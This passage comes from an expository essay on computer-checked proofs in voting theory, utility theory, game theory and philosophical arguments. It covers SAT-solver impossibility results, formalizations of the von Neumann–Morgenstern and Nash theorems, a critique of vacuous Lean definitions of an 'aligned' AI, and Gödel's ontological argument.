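- If b wins, voter 3 can report cba. Then c wins by majority, and voter 3 prefers c to b.
- If c wins, voter 1 can report abc. Then a wins by majority, and voter 1 prefers a to c.

This is a complete proof that the two principles cannot both hold for three voters and three candidates. A reader can check it without trusting the solver or the script that wrote the clauses.

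The premise that the rule picks at most one winner still matters, even though none of the seven clauses states it, because the strategyproofness clauses were written for single winners. If ties were possible, the same clauses would forbid a voter from bringing in any winner they like better than any one of the current winners, which is a far more demanding principle. A solver can show that a set of clauses is unneeded, but a person has to work out what the remaining clauses mean without them.

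The same list of clauses can have several minimal sets. Endriss first obtained one with 21 clauses and found the set of seven after shuffling the list. The impossibility doesn't depend on a principle that is missing from even one minimal set, so finding a principle in one set doesn't show that it is needed. To test that, one can delete all the principle's clauses and run the solver again. If the solver now returns a rule, the principle was needed. A proof assistant's report on unused premises leaves this question open. The solver's answer applies only to the number of voters and candidates in the test.

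Some minimal sets are too large to read as an explanation. For the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem with two voters and three candidates, Endriss reduced 1,445 clauses to a minimal set of 199.

### Ranking sets of possible outcomes

The method also applies to the choices of a single agent. Suppose an agent knows which outcomes each act might have but has no probabilities for them. To choose between acts, it has to rank sets of outcomes. In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2011) searched for principles for ranking sets that cannot all hold together.

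A theorem by Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg from 1984 was the starting point for research on the problem. It concerns two principles that look harmless:

- Dominance: adding an outcome that is better than everything in a set improves the set, and adding one that is worse than everything in it makes the set worse.
- Independence: if set A is better than set B, then adding the same new outcome to both does not make B better than A.

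According to the theorem, no complete and transitive ranking of sets satisfies both principles if there are at least six outcomes. Six outcomes form 63 non-empty sets, which an agent could rank in about 10⁹⁷ ways. Even so, a solver confirmed the theorem for six outcomes in about five seconds.

Geist and Endriss then collected 20 principles from the literature, treating completeness and transitivity as separate principles, and tested about a million combinations with up to eight outcomes. The search took roughly a day because one result often settles many others. For example, if a few principles clash, so does every larger collection that contains them. The search found 84 minimal impossibilities, some known and some new, in which dropping any principle or reducing the number of outcomes removes the conflict. There are fewer than 84 separate discoveries, because some of the 20 principles imply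 others and the same clash can therefore appear in several versions.

Tang and Lin had to prove new lemmas for each theorem, whereas Geist and Endriss proved one reduction that covers all 20 principles. If a ranking of sets satisfies the principles for ten outcomes, then deleting four outcomes, along with every set that contains any of them, leaves a ranking that satisfies the principles for six. Principles about all sets still hold for the sets that remain, and principles that require a set to have a certain kind of member still hold because the remaining sets keep all their members. An impossibility for six outcomes therefore extends to any larger number. The reduction does not cover a principle such as "there are at least seven outcomes", which deletion can make false. Geist and Endriss also had to leave out neutrality, under which the names of the outcomes make no difference, because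 their formal language could not express it.

Completeness belongs to the minimal set of axioms for Kannai and Peleg's theorem, so the other axioms in the set are consistent without it for six outcomes. This holds for any number of outcomes, because an agent could rank A at least as high as B exactly when A's best outcome is at least as good as B's best and A's worst is at least as good as B's worst. This ranking is transitive and satisfies dominance and independence, but it is incomplete because it does not compare a certain $50 with an act that might pay $0 or $100. Anyone who uses the theorem to argue that an agent must violate dominance or independence is therefore relying on completeness.

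In 2000, Walter Bossert, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published a theorem in which they claimed that only the min-max ranking of sets satisfies four given principles. This ranking compares the worst outcomes of two sets first, and the best ones only if the worst are equal. Ritxar Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that it violates independence. Geist and Endriss's search later showed that replacing it with another ranking would not fix the theorem, because no transitive ranking satisfies all four principles if there are at least four outcomes.

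Besides independence, the principles are a weak form of dominance, by which a better outcome for certain beats the risk of a worse one, and that risk beats the worse outcome for certain; uncertainty aversion, by which a middle outcome for certain beats a set with one better and one worse; and top monotonicity, by which replacing the better of two possible outcomes with something better still improves the set. Geist and Endriss give a short proof that they clash, which is easy to follow with outcomes of $1, $2, $3 and $4:

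1. By uncertainty aversion, {3} is better than {2, 4}. Adding $1 to both, independence makes {1, 3} at least as good as {1, 2, 4}.
2. By dominance, {1, 2} is better than {1}. Adding $4 to both, independence makes {1, 2, 4} at least as good as {1, 4}.
3. By top monotonicity, {1, 4} is better than {1, 3}. With step 2 and transitivity, {1, 2, 4} is better than {1, 3}, which contradicts step 1.

The program also produced a ranking of the sets for each choice of three of the four principles, so the contradiction needs all four. Giving up completeness does not remove the contradiction, since no step of the proof uses it.

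### Larger searches

Researchers can also use SAT solvers to strengthen theorems that have already been proved. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a majority vote between the two. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that if a voting rule always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, a voter can sometimes get a better winner by staying at home than by voting honestly, which is called the no-show paradox. Moulin's proof needed four candidates and 25 voters. Geist and Peters report that, together with Brandt, they reduced the number of voters to 12. They also showed that 12 is the smallest number possible with four candidates, because some such rule avoids the paradox with up to 11 voters.

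With four candidates and 12 voters, there are more than 10¹⁶ profiles, too many to write down. The researchers therefore began with rules that depend only on the margins of the majority votes between pairs of candidates. The resulting proof used only 10 of the 24 possible rankings, so they ran a new search over profiles built from those 10, this time without the restriction to margins. The solver again found a contradiction, which proved the impossibility in general because any rule for all profiles would also have to work for these. Proving a possibility requires a rule that works for every profile, and for 11 voters the solver found one that depends only on the margins.

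A rule can also assign a lottery over the candidates to each profile, which makes the number of possible rules infinite. Brandl, Brandt, Eberl and Geist handled this with an SMT solver, an extension of a SAT solver whose constraints can include inequalities between numbers, such as probabilities. They compared lotteries by expected utility. One lottery is at least as good as another for a voter if it has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that fits the voter's ranking. They proved that with at least four voters and four candidates, and with ties allowed in the voters' rankings, no rule has all of these properties:

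- It treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.
- It never chooses a lottery if another would be at least as good for every voter and better for someone.
- No voter can get a better lottery by reporting a false ranking.

About a million profiles were still too many to search. The researchers picked one profile in which a popular rule produces an inefficient lottery, and searched about 10,000 profiles that voters could reach from it through at most four false reports. Eberl then checked the theorem in Isabelle.

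### Where errors can enter

Even when the number of possible rules is finite, it grows very quickly with the number of candidates. Brandt and Geist (2016), in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, counted the rules that depend only on which candidate wins each pairwise majority vote. There are 50,625 of them for four candidates, about 10¹⁸ for five and about 10⁹⁵⁹ for seven. To make their searches feasible, they described elections by the results of these pairwise votes instead of the individual ballots. A simplification of this kind adds a step that the solver does not check, and here they had to prove by hand that strategyproofness can be expressed in terms of pairwise results.

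The reduction to a small case is another such step, and sometimes no reduction exists. In the example with three voters and the majority criterion, Geist and Peters easily extended the result to more candidates. But the only way they knew to extend it to more voters was to appeal to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which already implies the result.

A recent theorem shows that the extension can be false. Eberl and Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, studied rules that turn voters' strict rankings into a strict group ranking. They assumed that voters want the group ranking to differ from their own on as few pairs of alternatives as possible. A rule is then strategyproof if no voter can bring the group ranking closer to their true ranking by reporting a false one. Using solvers, they found that no strategyproof rule both treats all voters alike and respects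 unanimity when there are five alternatives and two voters, or four alternatives and four voters.

To extend these results, Eberl and Lederer add new alternatives at the bottom of every ranking and replace each voter with several copies. Copying two voters gives only even numbers of voters, and copying four gives only multiples of four, so the theorem covers even numbers when there are at least five alternatives and multiples of four when there are exactly four. With four alternatives and three or five voters, the solver found rules that satisfy all the principles. The paper's abstract states the impossibility for "at least four alternatives" without any condition on the number of voters. As with Wiedijk's remark about infinite societies, this summary is too broad, though the formal theorem is correct.

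The encoding may also be wrong. Researchers usually generate the clauses with a script, and Eberl and Lederer's script produced more than 59 million for five alternatives and two voters. If a bug makes a clause stronger than the principle it stands for, the solver may report a contradiction that the principles don't contain. A missing clause is easier to detect, because the solver may return a rule that violates a principle, and researchers can test that rule directly.

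A short minimal set protects against a faulty script, because people can check each of its clauses against the principles. This was not practical for Eberl and Lederer, whose smallest set for five alternatives involved about 200 profiles. The resulting proof takes more than 20 pages and applies strategyproofness more than 3,000 times. For four alternatives and four voters, the solver's reasoning involved thousands of profiles, and they could not produce a readable proof.

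One remedy is to verify the encoding in a proof assistant. Holliday, Norman and colleagues did this in Lean for a theorem about spoilers in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2023). Their main principle is that if a candidate would win without a newcomer and beats the newcomer head to head, the candidate must still win when the newcomer joins the race. They proved that no voting rule can satisfy this principle, treat all voters and all candidates alike, and meet limited requirements to avoid ties. They could not require a single winner in every election, because equal treatment alone forces a three-way tie when three voters rank the candidates abc, bca and cab.

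For an impossibility proof, the encoding must ensure that any voting rule satisfying the principles would also satisfy the formula. If the solver shows that nothing satisfies the formula, no such rule exists. In an appendix to the same paper, the researchers explain how they defined the formula in Lean and verified the encoding there, so that readers need not check how they constructed it. Lean did not include a SAT solver at the time, so they exported the formula and ran several standard solvers on it, all of which found it unsatisfiable. The proof therefore still relies on at least one of these solvers being right about the formula.

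Some solvers reduce that risk by recording their reasoning so that a separate program can check it. Geist and Endriss obtained such records for all but five of their 84 impossibilities. The exceptions were the ones that first arise with eight outcomes, for which they used a faster solver that doesn't produce these records.

Eberl and Lederer verified their whole theorem in Isabelle, including the small cases and the extension to larger numbers. A reader no longer has to trust the script, the solvers or the hand-written lemmas, but still has to judge whether the formal definitions capture the intended principles. For example, whether the Kemeny rule is strategyproof depends on how strategyproofness is defined. This rule chooses the group ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs in total, and it can reward false reports under Eberl and Lederer's definition. Bossert and Yves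 Sprumont had proposed a slightly weaker definition, which rules out a false report only if it moves the group ranking to one that lies between the voter's true ranking and the ranking an honest report would produce. Under that definition, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof for any number of alternatives.

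## What has been checked in utility theory and game theory?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, first published in 1944, is the main mathematical reason for describing an agent as a maximizer of expected utility. Researchers have formalized it in Isabelle and Lean. One axiom in the Lean version is slightly too strong, so the central theorem covers only agents that are indifferent between all their options.

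### The theorem and its four axioms

A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. For lotteries p and q, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q yields p with probability α and q otherwise. The theorem places four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two further axioms:

- Continuity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
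- Independence: p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for every r and every α greater than 0 and at most 1.

According to the theorem, preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q. Parsert and Kaliszyk, in *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory* (2018), proved both directions in Isabelle for finitely many outcomes, in almost 2,400 lines. The harder direction constructs the utility function:

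1. By completeness and transitivity, a finite set of outcomes has a best member B and a worst member W. By independence, no lottery is better than getting B for certain or worse than getting W for certain. If B and W are equally good, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, and a constant utility function will do.
2. Otherwise, independence implies that of two mixtures of B and W, the agent prefers the one with the larger share of B.
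3. By continuity, every lottery is exactly as good as some mixture of B and W. By step 2 there is only one such mixture, and its share of B is the lottery's utility.
4. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if a part of a lottery is replaced by something equally good. Replacing each outcome with its equivalent mixture of B and W shows that a lottery's utility is the weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

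For example, suppose the best outcome is $100, the worst is $0, and the agent finds $50 exactly as good as a 70% chance of $100. Then $50 has utility 0.7, and an even chance of $50 or $0 has utility 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of $100.

Continuity is the least obvious of the four conditions, but the theorem fails without it. An agent that first minimizes its chance of death, and considers money only to break ties, has complete, transitive and independent preferences. But no mixture of $100 and death is as good as $0 for this agent, because any chance of death makes the mixture worse than $0, and with no chance of death the mixture is just $100, which is better. No utility function represents these preferences.

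### What the Isabelle version makes explicit

The proof file *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) introduces each assumption only when the proof needs it. It starts with completeness, transitivity and independence, then adds that the set of outcomes is finite and non-empty, and finally adds continuity. This order shows that step 2 doesn't depend on continuity or on the number of outcomes. According to the 2018 article, the theorem also holds for infinite sets of outcomes, so the theorem doesn't need this proof's assumption of finiteness.

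The range of α matters too. If independence allowed α = 0, both mixtures would be r. Since r ≽ r, the axiom would then give p ≽ q for every p and q, so the agent would be indifferent between everything.

The formal axiom also puts r on the right-hand side of both mixtures. A reader of a pen-and-paper proof swaps the two sides without noticing, but Parsert and Kaliszyk had to prove a separate lemma for the version with r on the left. They describe this lemma as "never mentioned in literature anywhere".

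### An axiom that rules out every preference

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalized the theorem in Lean with somewhat different definitions. Parsert and Kaliszyk took lotteries from Isabelle's probability library and assumed separately that there are finitely many outcomes. Li defines a lottery as a function from a finite type to non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so finiteness is built into the definition. Li also splits independence into one axiom for strict preference and one for indifference, and proves that together they are equivalent to the usual single axiom.

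The important difference is in continuity. Li's axiom applies whenever p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r, where ≻ means "strictly better than". It requires one mixture of p and r that is strictly better than q and another that is strictly worse, with both shares strictly between 0 and 1. This is too strong, although the paper presents it as more precise than the classical axiom. Textbooks that use two mixtures assume p ≻ q and q ≻ r, but Li's axiom also applies when q is p itself. It then requires a mixture of p and r that is strictly better than p, even though r is worse than p.

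Independence rules this out. Li's first claim about mixtures, which Li proves, is that p is strictly better than any such mixture. The axioms therefore imply that p ≻ r never holds, so the only agent that satisfies them is indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem is true but trivial for this agent, because a constant utility function represents its preferences.

The usual test for inconsistent premises would not have caught the mistake, because the axioms are consistent. A search for an agent that satisfies them would succeed and return the indifferent one. A better test is to look for an agent with at least one strict preference, or to prove that agents who maximize expected utility satisfy the axioms. Li reports checking that such agents satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code proves this only for independence. A proof for continuity would have failed for an agent that prefers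 $100 to nothing, because no mixture of the two has a higher expected utility than $100.

The Isabelle theorem already includes this test because it is an "if and only if" statement. Its easier direction shows that every expected-utility maximizer satisfies the axioms, so the axioms can't be too strong in this way.

The fix is to require p ≻ q and q ≻ r, and to handle separately the cases where q is as good as p or r. Much of Li's work would still hold, including the lemmas about mixtures that don't use continuity. So would the argument that two utility functions for the same preferences can differ only in their zero point and scale.

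### Lean definitions of an "aligned" AI

In the abstract, Li also promises a rigorous foundation for applications in AI alignment. The relevant code begins with a structure, which in Lean is a list of data and conditions. Defining one proves nothing about any AI system. To show that a system fits the definition, someone has to supply the data and prove that they meet the conditions.

The data are the AI's preferences, its utility function, a relation representing human preferences, and a list of catastrophic outcomes. Besides the four axioms, there are three conditions:

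- Deference. The accompanying prose describes a sensible rule: if humans prefer p to everything that they prefer q to, the AI should find p at least as good as q. The code has p and q the wrong way round. If human preferences are transitive, the AI may never strictly prefer the option that humans like better.
- Safety. If a lottery carries any risk of catastrophe, there must be a lottery that the AI finds at least as good. This is always true, since every lottery is at least as good as itself.
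- Representation. The AI's preferences must follow the expected value of its utility function. This is the conclusion of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which the structure requires as a condition.

The structure also inherits the faulty continuity axiom, so an AI can qualify as aligned only if it is indifferent between all lotteries. Every such AI qualifies, whatever humans want and even if every outcome is catastrophic.

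Correcting continuity and deference would still leave the safety condition empty. Requiring a strictly better alternative to every lottery that risks catastrophe would not be enough. Suppose the AI gives one safe outcome utility 10, a catastrophe 9 and another safe outcome 0. Getting the first outcome for certain is strictly better than any lottery that risks the catastrophe, yet the AI would choose the catastrophe over the second safe outcome.

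The next part of the code concerns reward models, which learn a utility function from comparisons between lotteries. Its main statement is that if a model fits non-empty data with no direct contradictions, then the model's preferences are complete and transitive. The text says "We prove" results of this kind, but the code declares the statement as an axiom. If the preferences come from a utility function, as intended, the statement is true whatever the data, because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive.

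As written, however, the axiom is false. In Li's definition of a reward model, the utility-based preferences are only a default, which a user can replace. If the data contain a single comparison, a over b, a user can define a model whose only preference is that comparison. The model meets every condition, but its preferences are not complete, because they don't rank a against itself. The axiom thus contradicts the definitions, and anyone who uses it can prove any statement. Lean's command for listing axioms would at least show which theorems depend on it.

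Another function is supposed to compute utilities from an agent's choices between stocks. A comment gives 0.85 as the sample output for Apple, but the printed function is a placeholder that returns 0 for every stock. The text also mentions theorems that link learned rewards to alignment and limit the loss from safe exploration, but they don't appear in the printed code.

Li proves facts about lotteries and independence, but the alignment part consists almost entirely of definitions and unproved axioms and does not provide the promised foundation. Lean could not have detected this, because its kernel doesn't compare a definition with the comment above it.

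### Nash's theorem

In a game, each player's payoff depends on what all the players choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row gets 1 if the coins match, Column gets 1 if they differ, and the other player gets 0. Whatever they show, the player who gets 0 would have done better by switching, so there is no equilibrium without randomizing. If each tosses a fair coin, neither can gain by changing strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to their basic, or pure, strategies.

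Two formalizations, *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) and *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), use a map that turns each combination of mixed strategies into another. (Li here is Kai Li, not the Jingyuan Li of the utility paper.) For each of a player's pure strategies, the map computes how much the player would gain by switching to it, counting losses as zero. It adds this gain to the strategy's probability, then rescales the player's probabilities so that they add up to 1.

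Suppose both players of matching pennies always show heads. Column would gain 1 by switching to tails, so the weights for heads and tails become 1 and 1, and the map moves Column to an even chance of each. Row would gain nothing by switching, so the map leaves Row at heads.

Any combination that the map leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. If a combination is not an equilibrium, some player has a strategy with a positive gain. That player must also be using at least one strategy with no gain, since the strategies in use cannot all be better than their own average. Rescaling lowers the probability of that strategy, so the map changes the combination.

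The remaining step is to show that the map leaves some combination unchanged, which follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Ramos and colleagues took that theorem from Isabelle's library, whereas Lyu and Li proved it from a combinatorial result by Herbert Scarf, and their whole development takes 4,768 lines. Their proof concerns a continuous map on lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1:

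- Lay a grid over these lists, and label each grid point with a coordinate that the map does not lower. There always is one, because the total stays at 1.
- Scarf's theorem guarantees a small cluster of grid points with a suitable set of labels. As the grid becomes finer, a sequence of such clusters shrinks to a single point.
- At this point, the coordinates among the labels do not fall, and all the others are zero. Since the total stays at 1, no coordinate can rise either, so the map leaves the point where it is.

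A game has one such list for each player, and Lyu and Li combine them into one longer list. To recover a player's probabilities, they divide that player's part of the list by its total. This fails when the total is zero, a case that an informal proof could easily skip. Lyu and Li avoid it by first moving the combined list slightly towards the uniform one, in which all entries are equal.

### What the formal theorem requires

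*Game Theory Formalization in Lean*, the code repository for Lyu and Li's proof, states the theorem for finite games with at least one player and non-empty sets of pure strategies. It lists Lean's three standard axioms as the only ones the main results use.

The theorem must assume that every player's strategy set is non-empty. If Column in matching pennies had no strategies, there would be no combination of strategies, and so no equilibrium. The theorem need not assume that there is at least one player, because it is trivially true for zero players. Morrison posed a version that allows zero players as a challenge for AI provers in *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*, and four AI systems proved it between 25 May and 2 June 2026.

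The non-emptiness premise is implicit in the Isabelle proof. Ramos and colleagues represent the players and the strategies as types, and every type in Isabelle's logic has at least one member. A Lean user has to state the premise, because a Lean type can be empty.

Their theorem has a different restriction, which they acknowledge. All players must have the same finite type of pure strategies. As stated, the theorem does not cover a game in which one player has two options and another has three. To cover such a game, one can give the first player a duplicate of an existing option, apply the theorem, and add the duplicate's probability to the original's. This argument is easy, but it needs its own proof.

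Finiteness matters for both strategies and players. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and in a tie each gets one half. Whatever mixed strategy one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win with probability as close to 1 as they like. In an equilibrium, each player would need an expected payoff of 1, but the two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game has no equilibrium.

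A game with infinitely many players may have no equilibrium. Suppose there is one player for every whole number, and each chooses "in" or "out". Choosing "out" gives a payoff of 0. Choosing "in" gives 1 if only finitely many players are in, and −1 otherwise. No single player can change whether that number is finite. If players randomize independently, the number is either finite with probability 1 or infinite with probability 1. In the first case, every player prefers to be in, which would make the number infinite. In the second, every player prefers to be out, which would make it finite. Neither case is therefore an equilibrium.

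These examples depend on what counts as a probability. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) prove in *All Games Have Equilibria* that if probabilities need only be finitely additive, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium, however many players and strategies it has. Finite additivity requires the probability of two non-overlapping sets combined to be the sum of their probabilities, but the same need not hold for infinitely many sets. A player in the number game can then give each number probability zero and still be certain to name one.

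With probabilities of this kind, the familiar step of changing the order of a calculation can be invalid. Suppose both players in the number game use such a strategy. If we fix the first player's number first, the second player is certain to name a larger one, but if we fix the second player's number first, we get the opposite answer. In 1950 Samuel Karlin published a theorem that such equilibria exist in a broad class of two-player games. Khan and colleagues show that the theorem is false, and credit Yanovskaya with tracing the error in 1970 to the assumption that the order of calculation doesn't matter. This was a hidden assumption in the strict sense, and people found it without a proof assistant. An attempt to formalize Karlin's proof would have failed at this step, because it would have required a proof that the two orders agree.

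### Connecting models of games and auctions

The library *Game Theory in Lean4* covers many kinds of game, including sequential and repeated games, auctions and bargaining. It translates different ways of describing a game into a common core, so that they share a definition of what it means for a player to deviate. For games with private information, for example, it checks that two descriptions lead to the same equilibria.

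Like Parsert and Kaliszyk, the library's developers attach assumptions such as finiteness only to the theorems that need them. They therefore had to decide what an expected payoff means when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. If a strategy's expected gains are infinite but its expected losses are not, its expected payoff is +∞. If both are infinite, the expected payoff is undefined and the equilibrium test fails. A definition that ignored strategies with undefined payoffs could classify a situation as an equilibrium merely because the alternative couldn't be evaluated.

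Auction theory has similar gaps in its definitions. Parsert and Kaliszyk mention that the ForMaRE project of Kerber, Lange and Rowat formalized Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions. The simplest of these is the single-item second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed that a bidder in this auction can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to them.

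"The second-highest bid" has two readings when bids tie, and a formal definition has to pick one. Suppose the item is worth $9 to you and the other bids are $10 and $7. An honest bid of $9 loses, so you gain nothing. Now suppose you bid $10 and win the tie. If the phrase means the highest bid among your rivals, you pay $10 and lose $1. If it means the second-highest distinct amount bid, you pay $7 and gain $2, so Vickrey's theorem is false under that reading.

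A formal definition of a second-price auction also has to specify the price when there is only one bidder and so no second bid. Lean's mathematical library defines the least upper bound of an empty set of real numbers as 0. If a formalizer defined the price as the least upper bound of the rival bids, a lone bidder would get the item for free, even if nobody had considered that case.

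## Has the method worked on philosophical arguments?

Voting rules and games were already mathematics when people formalized them, but philosophical arguments usually start as prose. Many also depend on words such as "must", "could" and "ought", for which proof assistants have no built-in symbols. Formalizing philosophical arguments has still exposed errors in them. In the best-known case, from 2013, an automated prover found a contradiction in the premises of Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

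### Adding necessity to a proof assistant

Logicians usually analyse necessity in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Something is necessary at a world if it is true in every world that is possible from there, or "reachable", and possible if it is true in at least one of them. Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, puts this into Isabelle by treating a proposition as a function that takes a world and returns true or false:

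- "Not p" is true at a world if p is false there.
- "If p, then q" is true at a world unless p is true and q is false there.
- "Necessarily p" is true at a world if p is true at every world reachable from it.
- A proposition is valid if it is true at every world.

Logicians call this an embedding. The definitions use only functions and "for every", which Isabelle already has, so Sledgehammer and Nitpick can work with the new symbols straight away. Benzmüller also wrote a more literal embedding, which treats formulas as data and defines separately when each one is true. Isabelle proved automatically that the two embeddings agree.

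The user still has to decide which worlds are reachable from which. K, the weakest logic in this family, imposes no conditions on reachability. KB requires it to be symmetric: if one world can reach another, the second can reach the first. This amounts to the principle that whatever is true is necessarily possible. S5 also requires every world to reach itself, and any world reachable in two steps to be reachable in one.

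### Gödel's argument

Gödel showed the argument to the logician Dana Scott in 1970, and Scott presented a slightly modified version in a seminar. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*, formalized Scott's version. It says that some properties are "positive", without defining the word, and calls a being God-like if it has every positive property. There are five axioms:

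1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The last axiom needs two definitions. An essence of x is a property of x that necessarily implies every property x has. And x has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something that has that essence.

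The proof first shows that every positive property could belong to something. If nothing could have a particular positive property, that property would necessarily imply every property, because any claim about everything that has it is true when nothing does. It would therefore imply its own negation, which would also be positive, contradicting axiom 1. Since being God-like is positive, a God-like being is possible.

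Next, being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. Such a being has only positive properties, because if it had a property that wasn't positive, the negation of that property would be positive, and the being would have both. By axiom 4, its properties are positive in every reachable world, so every God-like being in those worlds has them too.

By axiom 5, a God-like being has necessary existence. So if one exists in some world, one exists in every world reachable from it. We already know that our world can reach a world with a God-like being. If that world can also reach ours, a God-like being exists in ours too, and the same reasoning applies to every other world.

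### The missing clause

Gödel's own manuscript defines an essence of x as a property that necessarily implies every property of x. It doesn't require x to have the property, and this makes the premises inconsistent:

- Consider the property of being different from oneself. Nothing can have it, so it necessarily implies every property, and by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything.
- If something had necessary existence, there would necessarily be something with each of its essences, and so something different from itself. This is impossible, so nothing can have necessary existence.
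- But necessary existence is positive, and any positive property could belong to something.

Gödel's premises therefore also prove that there is no God. Scott's extra clause blocks the first step, because nothing has the property of being different from itself. With the clause added, Nitpick finds a case that satisfies all the axioms, with one world and one God-like being.

The contradiction needs only axioms 1, 2 and 5 and the two definitions. Given just these, the prover Leo-II found it in about 7.5 seconds, but it ran out of time when given all the premises. People needed much longer to understand the refutation. In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo describe this work as time-consuming, and they reconstructed the refutation in Isabelle so that others could read it.

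In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (2025), Benzmüller and Scott recall that Scott added the clause because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. The clause also appears in some of Gödel's earlier notes, and nobody knows whether he left it out on purpose. In 1995, the philosopher Robert Adams observed that a property nothing could have would be an essence of everything and that this had undesirable consequences, but he did not say that the premises were inconsistent.

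Gödel's own proof needed more than the added clause, because his manuscript does not assume that being God-like is positive. It assumes that combining any two positive properties gives a positive property, and a footnote extends this to "any number" of them. The provers could not show that a God-like being is possible until Benzmüller and Scott turned the footnote into an axiom that covers infinite combinations. That axiom implies that being God-like, which combines all the positive properties, is positive. Scott's version assumes this directly.

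### Modal collapse

Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply that everything true is necessarily true. Howard Sobel noticed this implication, known as modal collapse, in the 1980s. Suppose you had coffee this morning. Then the God-like being has the property of being such that you had coffee this morning. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so anything God-like necessarily has this property. Since a God-like being necessarily exists, you necessarily had coffee this morning.

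Automated provers confirmed the result. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, note that one can read it as an argument against free will. Several philosophers have changed the axioms to avoid the result. C. Anthony Anderson, for example, kept only half of axiom 1, so that a property and its negation cannot both be positive, but it is possible that neither is. Anderson also redefined "God-like" and "essence". For this version, Nitpick found a two-world model in which something is true but not necessary.

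Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026), in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*, argue that Gödel intended the collapse, and that versions of his argument without it give up the idea of God as a maximum. A prover can show that the axioms imply the collapse, but whether that is a defect depends on what the author wanted.

The usual consistency test does not detect the collapse. The case Nitpick finds for Scott's axioms has only one world, where everything true is trivially necessary. Larger cases exist, but in all of them the same things are true in any two worlds that can reach each other. Li's continuity axiom for utility theory would have passed the same test. The remedy for both is to search for a case with the variety that the argument is supposed to allow, which here means two connected worlds that differ in some way.

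### Assumptions that come with the logic

Some assumptions belong to the logic, so they don't appear in the list of axioms. The last step of Scott's proof, which goes from a possible God-like being to one in our world, needs symmetry, meaning that if one world can reach another, the second can also reach the first. Without symmetry, Nitpick finds a counterexample with two worlds. Our world contains no God-like being but can reach a world that does, and that world cannot reach ours.

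Critics had objected to Gödel's use of S5. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo call this criticism "provably pointless" because the weaker logic KB is enough. That overstates the result, which answers critics who doubt the other conditions of S5 but not those who doubt symmetry. Benzmüller and Scott report that Scott's version also has counterexamples in S4, which keeps the other conditions and drops symmetry. Anyone who wants to reject the argument on logical grounds can therefore target symmetry.

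The proof of modal collapse depends on a different assumption, that "being such that you had coffee this morning" is a property. This is not one of the axioms, but Isabelle's logic lets any formula define a property, and an embedding inherits this unless the user prevents it. Some philosophers blame the collapse on this freedom, and Petr Hájek proposed restricting which formulas can define properties.

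Even "something exists" can be an assumption of this kind. Isabelle has no empty types, so if "there is" ranges over the whole type of individuals, something always exists. Benzmüller and Scott avoid this by adding a relation that specifies which individuals exist in which world. "There is a God-like being" then means that one exists in the world in question.

The embedding also works for obligation. In the simplest logic of obligation, "it ought to be that p" is true at a world if p is true in every world that is ideal from there. To prevent conflicting obligations, the logic normally requires at least one ideal world. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a puzzle that shows what can go wrong. Here is a version of it:

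- You ought to keep a promise.
- It ought to be that if you keep the promise, you don't apologize.
- If you don't keep the promise, you ought to apologize.
- You don't keep it.

In every ideal world you keep the promise and therefore don't apologize, so you ought not to apologize. But the last two statements imply that you ought to apologize. The four statements are therefore inconsistent in this logic, although they describe an everyday situation. A prover would report a contradiction, and an unwary user might blame the ethics instead of the logic. José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed a logic that avoids the problem by making obligations depend on circumstances, so what you ought to do after breaking a promise can differ from what you ought to do otherwise. Benzmüller mentions AI ethics as one application of such logics.

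### A paradox about abstract objects

Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects restricts which formulas define properties. It also distinguishes two ways of having a property. A living detective exemplifies the property of being a detective, whereas Sherlock Holmes encodes it, meaning that the property is part of the concept of Holmes. For any condition on properties, the theory provides an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet the condition.

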